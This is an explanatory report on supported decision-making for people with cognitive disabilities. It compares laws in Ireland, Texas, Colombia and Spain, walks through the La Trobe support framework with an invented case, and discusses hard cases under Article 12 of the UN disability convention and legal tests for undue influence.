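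A co-decision-maker has more power. The person still chooses him, but the two share the authority to decide. He must go along with her wishes unless he can reasonably foresee serious harm to her or someone else. In *Co-decision-making in the assisted decision-making (Capacity) Act 2015*, O'Keeffe (2025), a geriatrician in Galway, calls the concept new and challenging and says the capacity test that health professionals must apply to it is complex. A court chooses the representative in the top tier.

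Ireland places looser duties on outsiders than Texas does. According to Legal Blog's *Decision Making Act*, a summary for lawyers, someone who intervenes in a person's affairs under the Act must presume that she has capacity, and must normally consider the views of her assistant or co-decision-maker. The duty to consider views suits a doctor planning treatment better than a bank considering a loan. A bank can get more certainty from a co-decision-making agreement, because the Irish Statute Book's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2015) provides for registering these agreements and for proof of registration. It has no such provisions for assistance agreements, so a clerk who sees one learns mainly that the customer has asked for help.

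Colombia's Law 1996 of 2019 presumes that every adult can perform legal acts, and a disability is never a ground for restricting this. A bank therefore may not turn a customer away because of her disability, and she does not need a support agreement to open an account. If she wants an agreement, she chooses her supporters and signs before a notary or a conciliator. The notary must first interview her alone and check that the terms match her wishes. Supporters can help her understand and communicate, and they can represent her only if she has expressly authorised it. The agreement lasts five years at most. A judge can assign supporters to someone who cannot express their wishes by any means.

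In Colombia, a woman whose support agreement covers, say, selling property must use that support when she sells, or a court can later set the sale aside. She need not follow the advice. The rule gives a buyer a good reason to deal with her and her supporter together, but she gives up the option of selling alone until the agreement ends. In Texas she keeps that option, because the Act does not make support a condition of any decision. It also preserves her right to seek personal information without the supporter.

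Whichever statute applies, a supporter should find out before the first appointment what the bank or clinic expects to see. A clerk may direct questions to the supporter instead of the customer, or ask for a power of attorney, a document that would let the supporter act without her. The clerk may even take the supported decision-making agreement as proof that she can't decide.

### A framework for single decisions

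Bigby and Douglas (2016), of La Trobe University in Melbourne, set out seven steps for supporting a decision in *Support for Decision Making*, intended for relatives, volunteers, paid staff and even guardians. Supporters get to know the person, describe the decision and find out what she wants. Then they consider constraints such as money, work out how far she can decide by herself, reach the decision and carry it out. The steps overlap, and supporters may have to go back to earlier ones. Duffield, Koritsas and colleagues (2016) give the same warning about their own list in *Steps in decision-making support*, an information sheet from the Australian disability organisation Scope. Their list starts with the decision rather than the person.

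The evidence behind the La Trobe framework is respectable but limited. Douglas and Bigby (2018), in *Development of an evidence-based practice framework to guide decision making support*, describe a review of 54 papers and seven studies of their own with 52 adults with cognitive disabilities and 75 supporters. They call the reviewed literature weak. Only eight of the papers included people with brain injuries, and few were mainly about how to support a decision.

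The framework is designed to work under existing laws, including guardianship. The drawback is that someone who intends to make the decision for the person can follow most of the same steps. The Public Trustee of Queensland, a state body that manages other people's money, adapted the framework for its staff. According to its *Considering human rights in decision making*, the steps and principles stayed much the same, but "support for decision making" became "structured decision making".

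Bigby and Douglas illustrate the steps with a composite case of a woman with an intellectual disability who moves out of her late parents' house. Ruth, an invented example, is in a similar position. She is 36 and has lived in her sister Helen's spare room since their mother died. A support worker, Dan, visits every week. Ruth has 2,400 Australian dollars a month from a pension and a part-time job at a plant nursery, and she has said she wants a place of her own.

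### Knowing Ruth and describing the decision

The first step is to know Ruth well, including her likes, skills, and history, how her impairment affects her understanding, and how other people see her. Helen knows that Ruth hates being rushed. Dan knows that she says "yes" to strangers to make them stop talking. Her manager at the nursery knows that she plans a whole week's watering without help, which Helen doesn't realize. Each of them knows only part of what matters about Ruth, so Bigby and Douglas want one primary supporter to involve the others and settle differences between them.

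Support goes wrong here when the supporter's knowledge of the person is out of date or comes from a file. Helen may still be describing Ruth as she was when they were growing up. An observer could ask each supporter how Ruth shows that she dislikes something. If Helen answers with a diagnosis, or if she and Dan give different answers and have never compared them, they are not ready to interpret what Ruth wants.

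Next, the supporters describe the decision. They work out how much of Ruth's life it affects, who should be involved, what limits it, how much time there is, and what might follow from each option. Ruth is deciding where to live, with whom and from when. The flat on Mill Street is on the market, but it is one possible answer, so the supporters don't start by asking whether she should take it.

People often go wrong by accepting someone else's description of the decision. In one of the framework's examples, a woman named Ellie, who has a severe intellectual disability and doesn't speak, has crooked and decaying wisdom teeth. Her dentist advises taking out all her teeth in hospital, which would save money and pain in the long run. Ellie, her sister and her support staff get a second opinion, and after several months they choose a new dentist and a year of gradual treatment. If they had described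 the decision as "when should Ellie go into hospital?", she would have lost her teeth, however carefully they supported her.

Time can narrow a decision in the same way. Burgen's audit of women with cognitive impairments who contacted a pregnancy advisory service, cited by Douglas and Bigby, found that the timing of support could reduce the options a woman could consider. In Ruth's case, an observer should look at who set the deadline. If the letting agent set it, or it is the date when Helen's daughter needs the room, the supporters should find out whether missing it would have any consequences.

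### Finding out what she wants

Bigby and Douglas call the third step "blue sky". Ruth and her supporters think as widely as they can about options and preferences. They leave money and risk for later because people limit their wishes early. If the rent comes up in the first five minutes, Ruth will probably say what she thinks she can have rather than what she wants.

Her supporters also have to deal with her lack of experience. Someone who has only ever lived with family will often say that she is happy where she is, and she may be right, but she has nothing to compare it with. The woman in the framework's composite case says this. Over about a year, her sister and her support worker take her to see new apartments and to visit friends who live in shared units, and she spends weekends at a small respite house, at a friend's place, and alone in an apartment that the service owns. A supporter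 who had only asked her and written down the answer would have left her in a house she couldn't look after. In the guardianship version, the neighbours complain, the support worker refuses to visit, and the sister becomes guardian and moves her against her wishes.

Ruth tries a weekend alone in the service's flat, and another at the home of a friend from her drama group. She likes the quiet and rings Helen twice on the Saturday. She wants her own front door and a bus to the nursery. She also wants a windowsill with enough light for her seedlings, which nobody had thought of.

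For people who don't use words, supporters infer preferences from behaviour. Ellie, for example, could not picture living anywhere else, so the people who knew her listed what seemed to matter to her: she doesn't like having many people around, likes walking, hates cars, and likes seeing her friend Edward now and again. Bigby and Douglas expect supporters to be able to explain how they came to know each item on a list like this. An observer should be suspicious when the person's reported wishes exactly match the supporter's own taste, or when nobody can describe an occasion when the person showed one of those wishes.

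Some advice for dementia seems to conflict with the blue-sky step. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* reports several studies in which offering fewer options helped people who found too many confusing. Short phrases, unhurried conversations and reminders of earlier information also helped. The two kinds of advice are compatible if supporters explore widely and then bring the person a few real options. But whoever shortens the list strongly influences the outcome, and the person may never know what was removed. It helps to keep the long list and note who removed each option and why.

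### Bringing in the money

In the fourth step, Ruth and her supporters rank her preferences and fit them to what is possible. She has found two flats she likes, one in a new building for 1,300 dollars a month and an older one in a small block near Helen for 960. Food, bills, bus fares, medicines, the drama group and the cinema come to another 960. The new flat would leave her 140 dollars a month and the older one 480. Ruth also puts aside 150 a month for a holiday, which she could not do in the new building.

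Dan puts a month's income on the table in play money, and Ruth takes away the rent, then the food, then her other expenses, once for each flat. Bigby and Douglas call this kind of support breaking things down. Ruth sees that in the new building she would be ten dollars short for her holiday and have nothing left for a broken washing machine.

Some constraints can be changed. A two-bedroom flat in the new building costs 1,800 dollars, so with a flatmate Ruth would pay 900 and have 540 left over, but she would have to share her home. The woman in the framework's example faces the same trade-off, and she and her sister settle on an older unit where she can live alone.

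Supporters can get this step wrong in two ways. They may ignore a real limit, so that the plan collapses after a few months, or they may treat a worry as a limit. "Ruth can't live on her own because of the stove" is a worry until someone has watched her cook. An observer can ask where each constraint came from. The rent can be confirmed from the advertisement, but if the concern about the stove comes only from Helen, someone should let Ruth make dinner and see whether she can do it safely.

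### Staying neutral or challenging her

Suppose Ruth looks at the play money and says she still wants the new building. Dan thinks she will regret it, and published guidance conflicts on what he should do next.

Scope's *Decision-making support for people with cognitive disability* (2016) is a guide for disability workers in Victoria, Australia. In the passages that Craigie quotes, Scope asks workers to be neutral, which means not steering a person towards a decision because it fits the worker's own beliefs or is what the worker would choose. A worker who can't avoid influencing someone should find somebody else to support the person with that decision. People First, an advocacy organisation in Scotland, takes a different view. Its framework for supported decision-making says that "Good support will challenge the individual" but must never take away the person's right to decide.

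If Dan follows Scope's advice, he makes sure that Ruth understands the figures and then helps her apply. If she asks what he would do, he turns the question back to her. If he follows People First's advice, he might say, "You told me the holiday in March was the best week of your year. How will you pay for the next one?" He might also say that he thinks applying is a mistake.

On the question about the holiday, the two instructions differ less than they seem to. Scope's definition rules out influence that comes from Dan's beliefs, but the holiday is Ruth's concern, so reminding her of it helps keep her own wishes in view. Bigby and Douglas give a similar example, in which a woman's sister explains at the supermarket that buying a cheaper brand of tea would leave the woman more money for fruit. The woman buys the expensive tea anyway, but it was still reasonable for her sister to point this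 out.

Scope and People First do conflict over whether Dan should give his own opinion. Scope would have him hold it back, while People First seems to leave room for it. Scope's rule about finding someone else is also hard to follow if read strictly, because everyone who knows Ruth well has some influence on her. Helen wants her spare room back, so under this rule she should step aside, and Ruth would lose the person who understands her best. It would probably be better for Helen to tell Ruth that she wants the room back and leave the budget to Dan.

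The La Trobe framework contains the same tension. Bigby and Douglas ask supporters to stay neutral and put aside their own preferences. Yet the strategies they list from research include "introducing and nurturing the seeds of ideas", and a supporter has to choose which ideas to introduce. The research support for neutrality is also slight. In their 2018 account of their literature review, Douglas and Bigby base it on one paper, by Ellem and colleagues, about social work with marginalised people, in which decision support was only one topic.

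Neutrality makes most sense for supporters like Dan. He is paid, Ruth did not choose him, and he writes the notes that determine how much help she gets. A frank opinion from him may sound like an instruction, particularly to someone who says "yes" to make people stop talking. A friend whom Ruth picked and can ignore is better placed to challenge her. *Support for decision-making guidance in England*, a review of 40 sets of guidance, found that advice needs to vary with the kind of decision, the source of the person's difficulty and the supporter's relationship to them, so a single rule on neutrality would not suit every case.

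Both approaches can go wrong. A supporter who only appears neutral shows Ruth his favourite flat last, on a sunny morning, or leaves out a fact she would obviously want to know. A supporter who challenges badly objects only to the options he dislikes and keeps objecting after she has answered. An observer who hears Ruth change her mind at the end of a long conversation should ask her why, preferably on another day and without Dan in the room. In this case the question about the holiday is enough to make Ruth think again. She visits a possible flatmate, dislikes the noise of his television, and goes back to look at the older flat.

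### Reaching the decision and carrying it out

The fifth step is to work out what sort of decision this is. Bigby and Douglas describe three kinds. In a self-generated decision, Ruth has information and experience and decides by herself. In a shared decision, the supporters also help her weigh things she doesn't fully understand. In a substitute decision, the supporters may go against her preference, but only when acting on it would cause harm or break the law and she does not fully understand that. The UN Committee would not accept substitute decisions at all.

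Ruth knows which flat she wants and what each would cost her, so she makes that choice herself. She doesn't really follow what would happen if she left a twelve-month lease after four months, even after Dan has explained it twice, so they decide together to ask the agent for a six-month lease.

At this point, a substitute decision can pass for a shared one. Bigby and Douglas note that a shared decision "may resemble an informal substitute decision". Quiet agreement is weak evidence either way. *Transitioning to long-term care for older adults with intellectual disabilities*, a review of studies of such moves, found that relatives or staff had made the decisions, and that the people who moved did not see themselves as deciding and submitted to the advice they got. So an observer might ask Ruth what she turned down. If she can't name an option she rejected, or if Helen knew which sort of decision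 it would be before anyone had visited a flat, the decision was probably not shared.

If the supporters and the person can't reach a shared decision, Bigby and Douglas suggest that it may be appropriate to seek a more formal process, such as applying for a guardian. They mean this for cases of real conflict, but it is worrying because Ruth could lose the right to decide by disagreeing with her supporters, which gives her a reason to go along with them. The same problem arises when a doctor questions a patient's capacity only when she says no. Trying mediation first would be safer, but Douglas and Bigby found that supporters with competing views had no mediation process available.

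Ruth chooses the older flat. In the sixth step, Dan records her decision and her reasons, and tells the people who will have to act on it. Smaller decisions follow, such as when to move, what furniture to buy, how to pay the rent and who holds the spare key. The supporters should go back through the steps for each one, but they often forget. Helen has a sofa to give away and strong views about the key, so she may end up making these decisions for Ruth. If she does, Ruth's support will have ended the day she signed for the flat.

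In the framework's examples, Edward, Ellie's friend, leaves an institution for a house that his sister picked. Bigby and Douglas point out that he can still help choose the colour of his bedroom, the furniture and who gets the room with a door to the garden. These choices matter to someone who has had very few, but they don't replace a say in where he lives or whether he goes on seeing Ellie, who moved to a different town because her own sister lives there. An observer should look at which decisions the person takes part in as well as how many.

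The last step is to carry out the decision. Bigby and Douglas say that this step often falters because the money or power needed lies with someone who took no part in the earlier ones. In Ruth's case, the agent wants a guarantor, and the disability service has to agree to fund someone on call at night. Nobody refuses, but emails go unanswered and the agent lets the flat to another tenant. The signs of this failure are that the decision exists on paper but the person's life hasn't changed, and no one can say whose turn it is to act. The supporters may then need to find Ruth an advocate or become advocates themselves, which is a different job from helping her decide. Dan, for example, can hardly be neutral in an argument with the service about her funding, and he shouldn't try to be.

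The move need not be final. The woman in Bigby and Douglas's composite case rented out her parents' house and rented a home nearby, with staff on call. After three years, she and her sister decided to sell the house and buy her a home in the building where she was renting. Renting first let her find out whether she liked living alone while she still had the house to go back to.

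## What to do when a person's wishes are unclear, conflicting or dangerous

Ruth could say which flat she wanted, and she could move out if it turned out badly. Other people's wishes can be much harder to work out, or much riskier to follow. A man in a coma can't tell anyone whether he wants an operation. A woman in a psychotic episode may refuse the medicine she asked for last month. Someone else may say clearly, every time anyone asks, that he wants to do something that will probably ruin his health. *Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights*, a 2023 book from Cambridge University Press, reports that writers on Article 12 call these "hard cases", meaning cases that a guardian would once have settled and that supported decision-making has trouble settling.

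### When nobody can learn what the person wants

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities accepts a best interpretation of a person's wishes only after "significant efforts" to find out what they are. Those efforts succeed more often than people expect. De Sabbata reports in *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* (2020) that some people with dementia can state their wishes once someone moves them to a quieter place or explains the decision more simply. Someone who seems confused one day may be clear about the same question the next. If the decision can wait, supporters should ask again at another time and with different people in the room.

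Suppose supporters have tried and failed to learn what a person wants. Martin, a retired bus driver, has been unconscious since a stroke three weeks ago. His doctors expect him either to die or to wake with severe disabilities, and they ask his family whether to continue long-term ventilation. De Sabbata describes the family's task as reconstructing his wishes from his behaviour, earlier statements, the context and reasonable presumption, then finding the choice closest to what he would want.

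Martin's wife remembers him saying of a colleague on a ventilator, "Never do that to me." His daughter remembers that he said it at a funeral, after several drinks, and that when he had a heart attack two years later, he accepted every treatment the hospital offered. His brother says that Martin has always hated hospitals. A remark about this treatment should count for more than a general dislike of hospitals, and what Martin did when his own life was in danger probably counts for more than what he said about a colleague. The evidence slightly favours treatment, and doctors can stop a ventilator later but can't reverse a death, so the family might agree to ventilation for two months and then reconsider.

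A doctor who asks what is in Martin's best interests would start from his prognosis, his pain and his chances of recovery. The best-interests and best-interpretation standards often give the same answer, but they differ when someone has unusual values. If a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood all her adult life arrives unconscious after a crash, a doctor who looks only at her medical welfare will give her a transfusion, while a supporter who interprets her wishes faithfully will refuse it. Actual best-interests laws consider more than medical welfare. The Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales requires the decision-maker to consider a person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values. But the decision-maker then weighs these against the person's welfare, whereas under a best interpretation her welfare matters to the extent that it mattered to her.

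All this depends on having a history to interpret. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has written about her daughter Sesha, who doesn't speak, is close to her family and carers, and loves music, especially Beethoven. Her history makes it easy to infer that she would enjoy a concert. But suppose a surgeon offers her an operation that would cause a month of pain and then make walking easier. Sesha may never have shown how she would weigh pain now against comfort later, and she may have no view about it. Her mother might have to choose for her, however well she knows her.

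A coma patient who has no friends and left no papers poses a similar problem. John Dawson, a legal scholar whose criticism De Sabbata summarises, objects that the Committee doesn't explain what to do when someone hasn't clearly expressed her views. In that case, supporters should probably use whatever they know about the person, fill the gap with what most people would want, and record how much of the decision came from each.

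### Whether a best interpretation is a substitute decision

Dawson also complains that the UN Committee never clarifies when reconstructing someone's likely wishes becomes deciding for them. The Committee's definition of substitute decision-making gives an awkward answer. Since a 2018 correction, an arrangement meets that definition if someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will, even if the decision-maker follows the person's likely wishes.

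Suppose Martin named nobody in advance, and a tribunal appoints his daughter to interpret his wishes. He keeps his legal capacity on paper, and she bases her answer on what he would want. But Martin did not choose her, and the tribunal could appoint her without his agreement. Her role therefore seems to fall within the Committee's definition of substitute decision-making, so states would have to abolish the arrangement they need to carry out the Committee's own fallback. The Committee presumably doesn't intend this. It could say that the daughter only interprets Martin's wishes and doesn't decide for him, but critics question whether that is true.

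A daughter who interprets the wishes of a parent in a coma is, in the ordinary sense, making a decision. The doctors ask her, she weighs conflicting evidence, and a different daughter might have given a different answer. The 2023 Cambridge book quotes the psychiatrist and ethicist Scott Kim, who thinks people inevitably decide for others at times, "whether we acknowledge this or not". For someone in a coma, a best interpretation of their wishes is much the same as substituted judgement.

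The new standard is still worth having, even though someone else decides for Martin. His daughter has to give reasons that are about him, and his brother can challenge her with other facts about him. A guardian who applies best interests can defend almost any cautious choice without mentioning him. When nobody can consult the person, much of the argument over abolishing substitute decision-making is about what to call whoever decides, but the argument has more substance when the person can speak and says no.

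### When a present wish goes against lasting values

Paragraph 4 of Article 12 requires safeguards that respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". The drafters did not explain what to do when these conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler argues that a person's will consists of her deeply held and fairly stable beliefs, values and commitments, while her preferences are what she wants at the moment. The two usually agree, so the difference goes unnoticed. When they conflict, Szmukler would generally give priority to her will, even if someone else then has to act on it against her present wishes.

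In one of the cases that Paul Appelbaum uses against the Committee, a man with psychosis refuses to eat because he believes his food is poisoned. He refuses food because he wants to live, so a doctor who treats him against his objections can claim to be serving his will. He might still eat sealed food from a shop he chooses, or eggs he boils himself. If this fails and he goes on starving, Szmukler's argument supports treating him, but the Committee's position does not. The Committee requires respect for a person's capacity to decide "at all times, including in crisis situations", and treats forced psychiatric treatment as a violation of Article 12.

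Anorexia is a harder case for Szmukler. A woman of 25 who has restricted her food since she was 13 may value thinness more steadily than anything else. If stability makes a wish part of a person's will, her wish to be thin is part of her will. To conclude that she really wants to live and finish her degree, someone has to decide which of her values are her own and which come from the illness. Her doctors will probably decide this, and they already believe that she should eat. They would need evidence from her, such as what she says on better days, whether she has ever asked for help, and what she regrets giving up.

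Dementia raises a different problem because the change is usually permanent. A lifelong vegetarian with advanced dementia takes ham from her neighbour's plate and plainly enjoys it. Peterson and colleagues, who want supporters to act as stewards of a person's "life vision", would have some reason to keep the ham away from her. But she will probably never mind eating meat again, and it seems unkind to deny her something she likes for the sake of principles she no longer has. The case for putting a person's will ahead of her present wish is stronger when a false belief drives that wish, the state is likely to pass, and she will be able to say afterwards whether her helpers were right.

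A person's lasting values can also show that their quiet acceptance is weak evidence of what they want. The Cambridge book describes Jess, a 76-year-old with advanced dementia who lives with her son on the family's land. He has locked her in the laundry under the house to stop her wandering. She doesn't object, and she has always favoured him over her other children. Neighbours call the police, who find her malnourished and soiled. The book uses her as a case where a substitute decision-maker may be necessary. Yet an interpreter who knew that Jess had always been house-proud would hardly conclude that she wanted to live like this. Jess also always wanted the land to stay in the family, and her helpers can respect that wish once she is out.

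People who have been through a crisis can try to plan for another by writing an advance directive. A woman with bipolar disorder might write: "If I have gone three nights without sleep and started giving money away, take me to hospital, even if I refuse." Matthé Scholten and Jakov Gather, who criticise the Committee's interpretation, doubt that advance directives make sense under it. A directive lets someone with mental capacity plan for a time when she lacks it, and the Committee does not let the law make that distinction. The Committee's partial answer is that the person should state in the directive when it takes effect and when it stops. The woman could then choose sleepless nights as her trigger, and nobody would need to assess her mental capacity.

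But suppose that on the fourth night she tells everyone to tear up the document. If she keeps full legal capacity in a crisis, she can presumably cancel it, and it fails in the situation she wrote it for. If her helpers follow the directive, they take her to hospital by force. The Committee allows decisions about a person's body or mind only with her free and informed consent, but it doesn't explain whether consent she gave in March still counts if she refuses in June. A legislature that wants to offer binding directives will have to decide this.

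### When the wish is clear and dangerous

The Committee recognises "the right to take risks and make mistakes" in its general comment's paragraph on undue influence, where it warns states against protecting people so thoroughly that they can no longer choose. The argument again rests on equality, since nobody appoints a guardian for adults without disabilities who smoke or climb without ropes. A disabled person who is never allowed to make a bad decision also has little chance to learn from one.

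The right doesn't mean that supporters should stand back. Alex, another of the Cambridge book's examples, is 30 and has an intellectual disability. He is afraid of the dentist and refuses treatment. People who know him connect the fear with abuse he suffered as a child, and counselling hasn't helped. Without treatment he will lose all his teeth and live mostly on puréed food. He loves good food and enjoys sharing it with others. His supporters suspect he thinks his teeth will get better on their own and he will soon be eating steak again.

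Alex's refusal is clear, but he also clearly wants to keep eating steak, and he may not know that he can't have both. His supporters should first find out whether he does. They could show him photographs of untreated teeth, introduce him to someone who has lost their teeth, or have him try puréed food for a day. They could also try to reduce his fear by letting him choose the dentist, visit the surgery without sitting in the chair, bring a friend, or have sedation if he wants it. Ellie's supporters found a new dentist and spread her treatment over a year, and nobody had to override her.

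If all this fails, defenders of abolition would let Alex refuse treatment even if his teeth fall out. Many people without disabilities lose teeth because they fear dentists, and no court orders them to have treatment. A critic can reply that those people know their teeth won't recover, and that Alex, if his supporters are right, does not. That difference matters, but a supporter can easily exaggerate it, since "he doesn't understand" is the natural explanation for a refusal one thinks foolish. In 2012 a New Zealand court did order dental treatment for an adult who had refused it.

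Critics of the Committee have proposed several limits on the right to take risks. In 2014 the Australian Law Reform Commission proposed letting a representative override someone's will and preferences only where necessary to prevent harm. This rule is simple but broad, because even losing a tooth is a harm. Wayne Martin and colleagues at the Essex Autonomy Project would keep a functional test of mental capacity and allow a substitute to decide when fostering a person's autonomy conflicts with protecting her life or safety. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argue for exceptions when informed consent is impossible, particularly where life is at risk, and mention coma, severe infectious disease and neurological conditions.

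Limiting a person's choices because of harm alone is hard to defend if the limit applies only to disabled people, because it would stop them from taking risks that other people may take, such as smoking. Requiring both serious harm and a failure to understand it would be fairer. It would be fairer still to apply that rule to everyone, including a delirious heart patient, as Szmukler proposes. Danger to others needs no special rule for disabled people. Criminal and public health law already restrict everyone, and the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities does not object to limits that apply to all on the same basis.

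### The dispute over last-resort decisions

Defenders of the Committee's call to abolish all substitute decision-making argue on principle that law treats people as persons by recognising their choices, so someone whose choices have no legal effect becomes a kind of non-person in law and loses her other rights too. They also make a practical argument, which is harder to answer, that busy courts and families will use a fallback if one exists. Czech courts, for example, use substitute decision-making far more often than they approve support agreements.

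Critics from the Essex Autonomy Project point out that Article 12 of the treaty nowhere calls for the abolition of substitute decisions. Loper and Petersen (2021), in *Legal Capacity and the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, add that states should consider the Committee's general comments carefully but are not bound by them. Scholten and Gather object that legal power doesn't give people autonomy if they can't judge which treatment fits their own idea of a good life, and they worry that intensive support is slow and expensive. Dawson adds that considering a person's state of mind often helps her, for instance by sparing her an undeserved punishment.

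The Cambridge book makes a more ambitious argument based on the indivisibility of human rights, the principle that rights depend on one another and that the right to health or housing counts as much as the right to decide. A state that protects Jess's legal capacity while she starves in a laundry has therefore not protected her rights. On this reading, Article 12 permits a substitute decision as a last resort and may sometimes require one. Loper and Petersen make the related point that, for people with profound impairments, compassionate care and money may matter at least as much to their dignity as individual choice.

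This corrects a real imbalance in the debate, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. The Committee also wants supported decision-making to protect life and physical integrity, so both sides accept that Jess has all of these rights. They disagree about what happens when an adult refuses the protection. The indivisibility of rights doesn't determine which one should give way, since Alex's right to refuse a dentist is included along with his right to health. Someone still has to weigh them, and guardians have a long record of favouring safety.

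Loper and Petersen also think that the demand for abolition has backfired. The Committee criticises even leaders in the field, such as Canada and Australia, and governments that expect criticism whatever they do may prefer to leave their laws alone. Their main example is Hong Kong, where the treaty has applied since 2008 but the government has not implemented Article 12. But Hong Kong had already done nothing for six years when the Committee issued its general comment, so the comment can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that governments build up support gradually, with Ireland's tiers as a possible model. *Article 12 CRPD* acknowledges, in favour of abolition, that defenders of guardianship have re-examined what they took for granted merely because the treaty might forbid it.

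Disabled people are also divided. The same commentary notes that some disability organisations and psychiatric survivors support functional tests in mental health law. It quotes the survivor Anne Plumb, who says "the issue for me is not intervention as such" but its nature and consequences. People with dementia, perhaps the largest group affected in industrialised countries, seem to have had little part in negotiating the article.

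A narrow exception seems hard to avoid when someone is about to die because of a false belief that may pass. But the abolitionists have good reason to distrust the words "last resort", because a court can easily write them into an order.

### A man who hoarded rubbish

Spain's Law 8/2021 abolished declarations of incapacity and replaced guardianship for adults with *curatela*, a form of support that should normally consist of assistance. A curator may represent the person only in exceptional cases. The law came into force on 3 September 2021. Five days later, the Tribunal Supremo, Spain's highest civil court, applied it to a man who wanted no support at all (*Sentencia 589/2021, de 8 de septiembre de 2021*).

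The man, called Damaso in the published text, was 66 in 2018 and lived alone in Oviedo with no known close relatives. Neighbours told the public prosecutor that he was filling his flat with junk and food from street bins and had not seen a doctor for years. A forensic doctor diagnosed Diogenes syndrome, a pattern of extreme self-neglect and hoarding, with a possible personality disorder. Damaso answered the judge's questions precisely and coherently. He said that he took only things in good condition and had saved money by not spending, and he mentioned a deposit of 150,000 euros. The trial court found no emergency that had put him or others at immediate risk, but it still modified his legal capacity and authorised the regional government, as his guardian, to enter the flat and clean it.

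Damaso appealed and lost. He then argued before the Tribunal Supremo that a "possible" disorder could not justify sending strangers into his home against his will and at his expense. When the law changed, he repeated that he wanted no measures, and added that the town council could take any action within its own powers.

The judges struck out the modification of his legal capacity, as the new law required, and replaced the guardian with a curator, but kept the cleaning measure. The Civil Code requires courts to *atender* in every case to the person's will, wishes and preferences. The judges noted that this Spanish verb can mean either to take something into account or to grant a request, and concluded that a court must always seek out and consider what the person wants but need not always follow it. They also pointed out that if the person objects to support, the law ends the ordinary proceedings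 and allows a contested trial, which would be pointless if the objection always decided the outcome.

They reasoned that the disorder itself kept Damaso from seeing his decline, and that leaving him alone out of respect for his stated wishes would be "una crueldad social", a social cruelty. They added that, without the disorder, he would agree to prevent or relieve his own degradation.

That last step resembles Szmukler's argument and a best interpretation, but the judges cited no evidence about Damaso himself. They mentioned former friends who now kept away from him, and nobody seems to have asked those friends how he used to live or what he cared about. The judges described what almost anyone would want, which is close to a best-interests finding expressed in terms of will and preferences. Their reading of *atender* also depends on the Spanish code. Article 12 of the treaty uses the verb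 "respect", which is harder to satisfy by listening to someone and then doing the opposite.

Under the Committee's 2018 definition, this is substitute decision-making, because a court imposed the curator over his express opposition. The judges themselves accepted that, as long as he refused help, others would have to decide for him in this matter. He formally won part of his appeal but ended up with more intervention than before, because the final order added medical care for his disorder to the cleaning. *La guarda de hecho*, a Spanish legal article, reports that the judgment caused some unease among disability associations.

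The order was still much narrower than plenary guardianship. Damaso kept control of his money and everything else outside the order. The curator must try to win his cooperation and may use compulsion only where strictly necessary. A court must review the measures every six months. The prosecutor, who proposed that interval, thought Damaso might improve quickly with treatment and come to accept help, in which case he would no longer need a curator.

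Damaso's own suggestion deserved more attention than it got. If the problem was the smell on the stairs, the council could have dealt with him like any other householder, without a court having to consider his mental state. But a council order would not have got him to a doctor, so the case for a curator has to rest on the harm to Damaso himself.

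## How to tell undue influence from legitimate influence

Article 12 requires safeguards that keep support free of undue influence, but every supporter influences the person they help. When Ruth was considering an expensive flat, her support worker Dan gave her ordinary help by asking how she would pay for another holiday, and she changed her mind. If her sister Helen had instead wanted Ruth to stay with her, and had sighed about the rent every evening until Ruth stopped mentioning flats, that would have been undue influence. Ruth might then have told everyone that she was happy in the spare room, and Dan would have recorded this as her wish.

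Where the law draws the line matters because a court can usually cancel a decision made under undue influence. Craigie sorts the existing tests, along with one of her own, into six models and concludes that three would suit supported decisions.

### The UN Committee's list

In its general comment, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities accepts that everyone can come under undue influence and that people who rely on support may be at greater risk. Any protection must also respect their right to take risks. The Committee finds undue influence where the interaction between the supporter and the person supported includes signs of "fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation". Craigie calls this a "modes of influence" model because it depends on how the supporter behaves, regardless of the effect on the decision. The model comes from a treaty body, so it has no leading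 case.

A list like this is easy to use. A nurse can notice that Ruth goes quiet whenever Helen comes in, and a bank clerk can notice that a supporter has misstated an interest rate. It also leaves most supported decisions valid, which matters to people who fought to give them legal force.

But it misses kindly, well-meant steering. Suppose Helen believes that Ruth will be lonely on her own. She never raises her voice or says anything false. She talks about how nice company is, cooks Ruth's favourite dinner on the days when Ruth hasn't mentioned moving, and tells Dan that the idea seems to be fading. After three months it has faded. Someone could call this manipulation, but if that word covers every way a loving relative gets what she wants, the list no longer gives supporters clear guidance. Craigie rejects the model because a supporter's influence can be profound and invasive without any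 obvious threat or trick.

The list may also cast suspicion on supporters who have done nothing wrong. For example, a man with paranoia might show fear of a supporter who has treated him well.

People First, the Scottish advocacy organisation that wants supporters to challenge people, defines undue influence more broadly. Under its framework, which Craigie quotes, influence is undue when someone makes a person act "in a way that is different to their free will". Examples include threats, manipulation, unsound advice and withheld information, but other kinds of influence can also count. The test is whether the decision is still the person's own, which English courts have also long asked.

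### Leading and driving

The classic English statement of the distinction comes from *Hall v Hall*, an 1868 case about a will. The judge, Sir J. P. Wilde, accepted persuasion and appeals to affection, gratitude or pity, but objected to pressure that overpowers someone's volition "without convincing the judgment", even if nobody uses or threatens force. The person making the will, he said, "may be led but not driven". Lawyers say that someone who has been driven has had their will overborne.

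Helen's influence is legitimate if she persuades Ruth that she would be lonely if she left. It is undue if Ruth still wants to leave but stays because she can't face another evening of Helen's sighing, however kindly Helen meant it. A threat alone doesn't prove undue influence, because Ruth might ignore it and stay for her own reasons.

The same words can overpower one person's will but not another's. In *Edwards*, a later case about a will, Lewison J explained that just talking to a weak and ill person may tire her so much that she agrees to anything to get some quiet.

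*Re T* (1992) applied this approach to medicine. T was pregnant, and her mother was a Jehovah's Witness, a faith that T had renounced. Right after spending time alone with her mother, T unexpectedly brought up blood transfusions and refused them. Her baby was stillborn, and T then became seriously ill and lost consciousness. The first judge thought that her mother had influenced her without destroying her volition, but the Court of Appeal found ample evidence that the influence was undue.

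Lord Donaldson, who led the court, told doctors to ask whether a patient means what she says. She may only want a quiet life or to satisfy someone else, or she may have been persuaded so heavily that she can no longer think for herself. He asked them to consider how far pain, exhaustion or depression has weakened her will, how close she is to the person persuading her, and whether the arguments are of an especially forceful kind, such as religious ones. T's mother presumably acted in good faith, so this test covers a case that the UN Committee's list might well miss.

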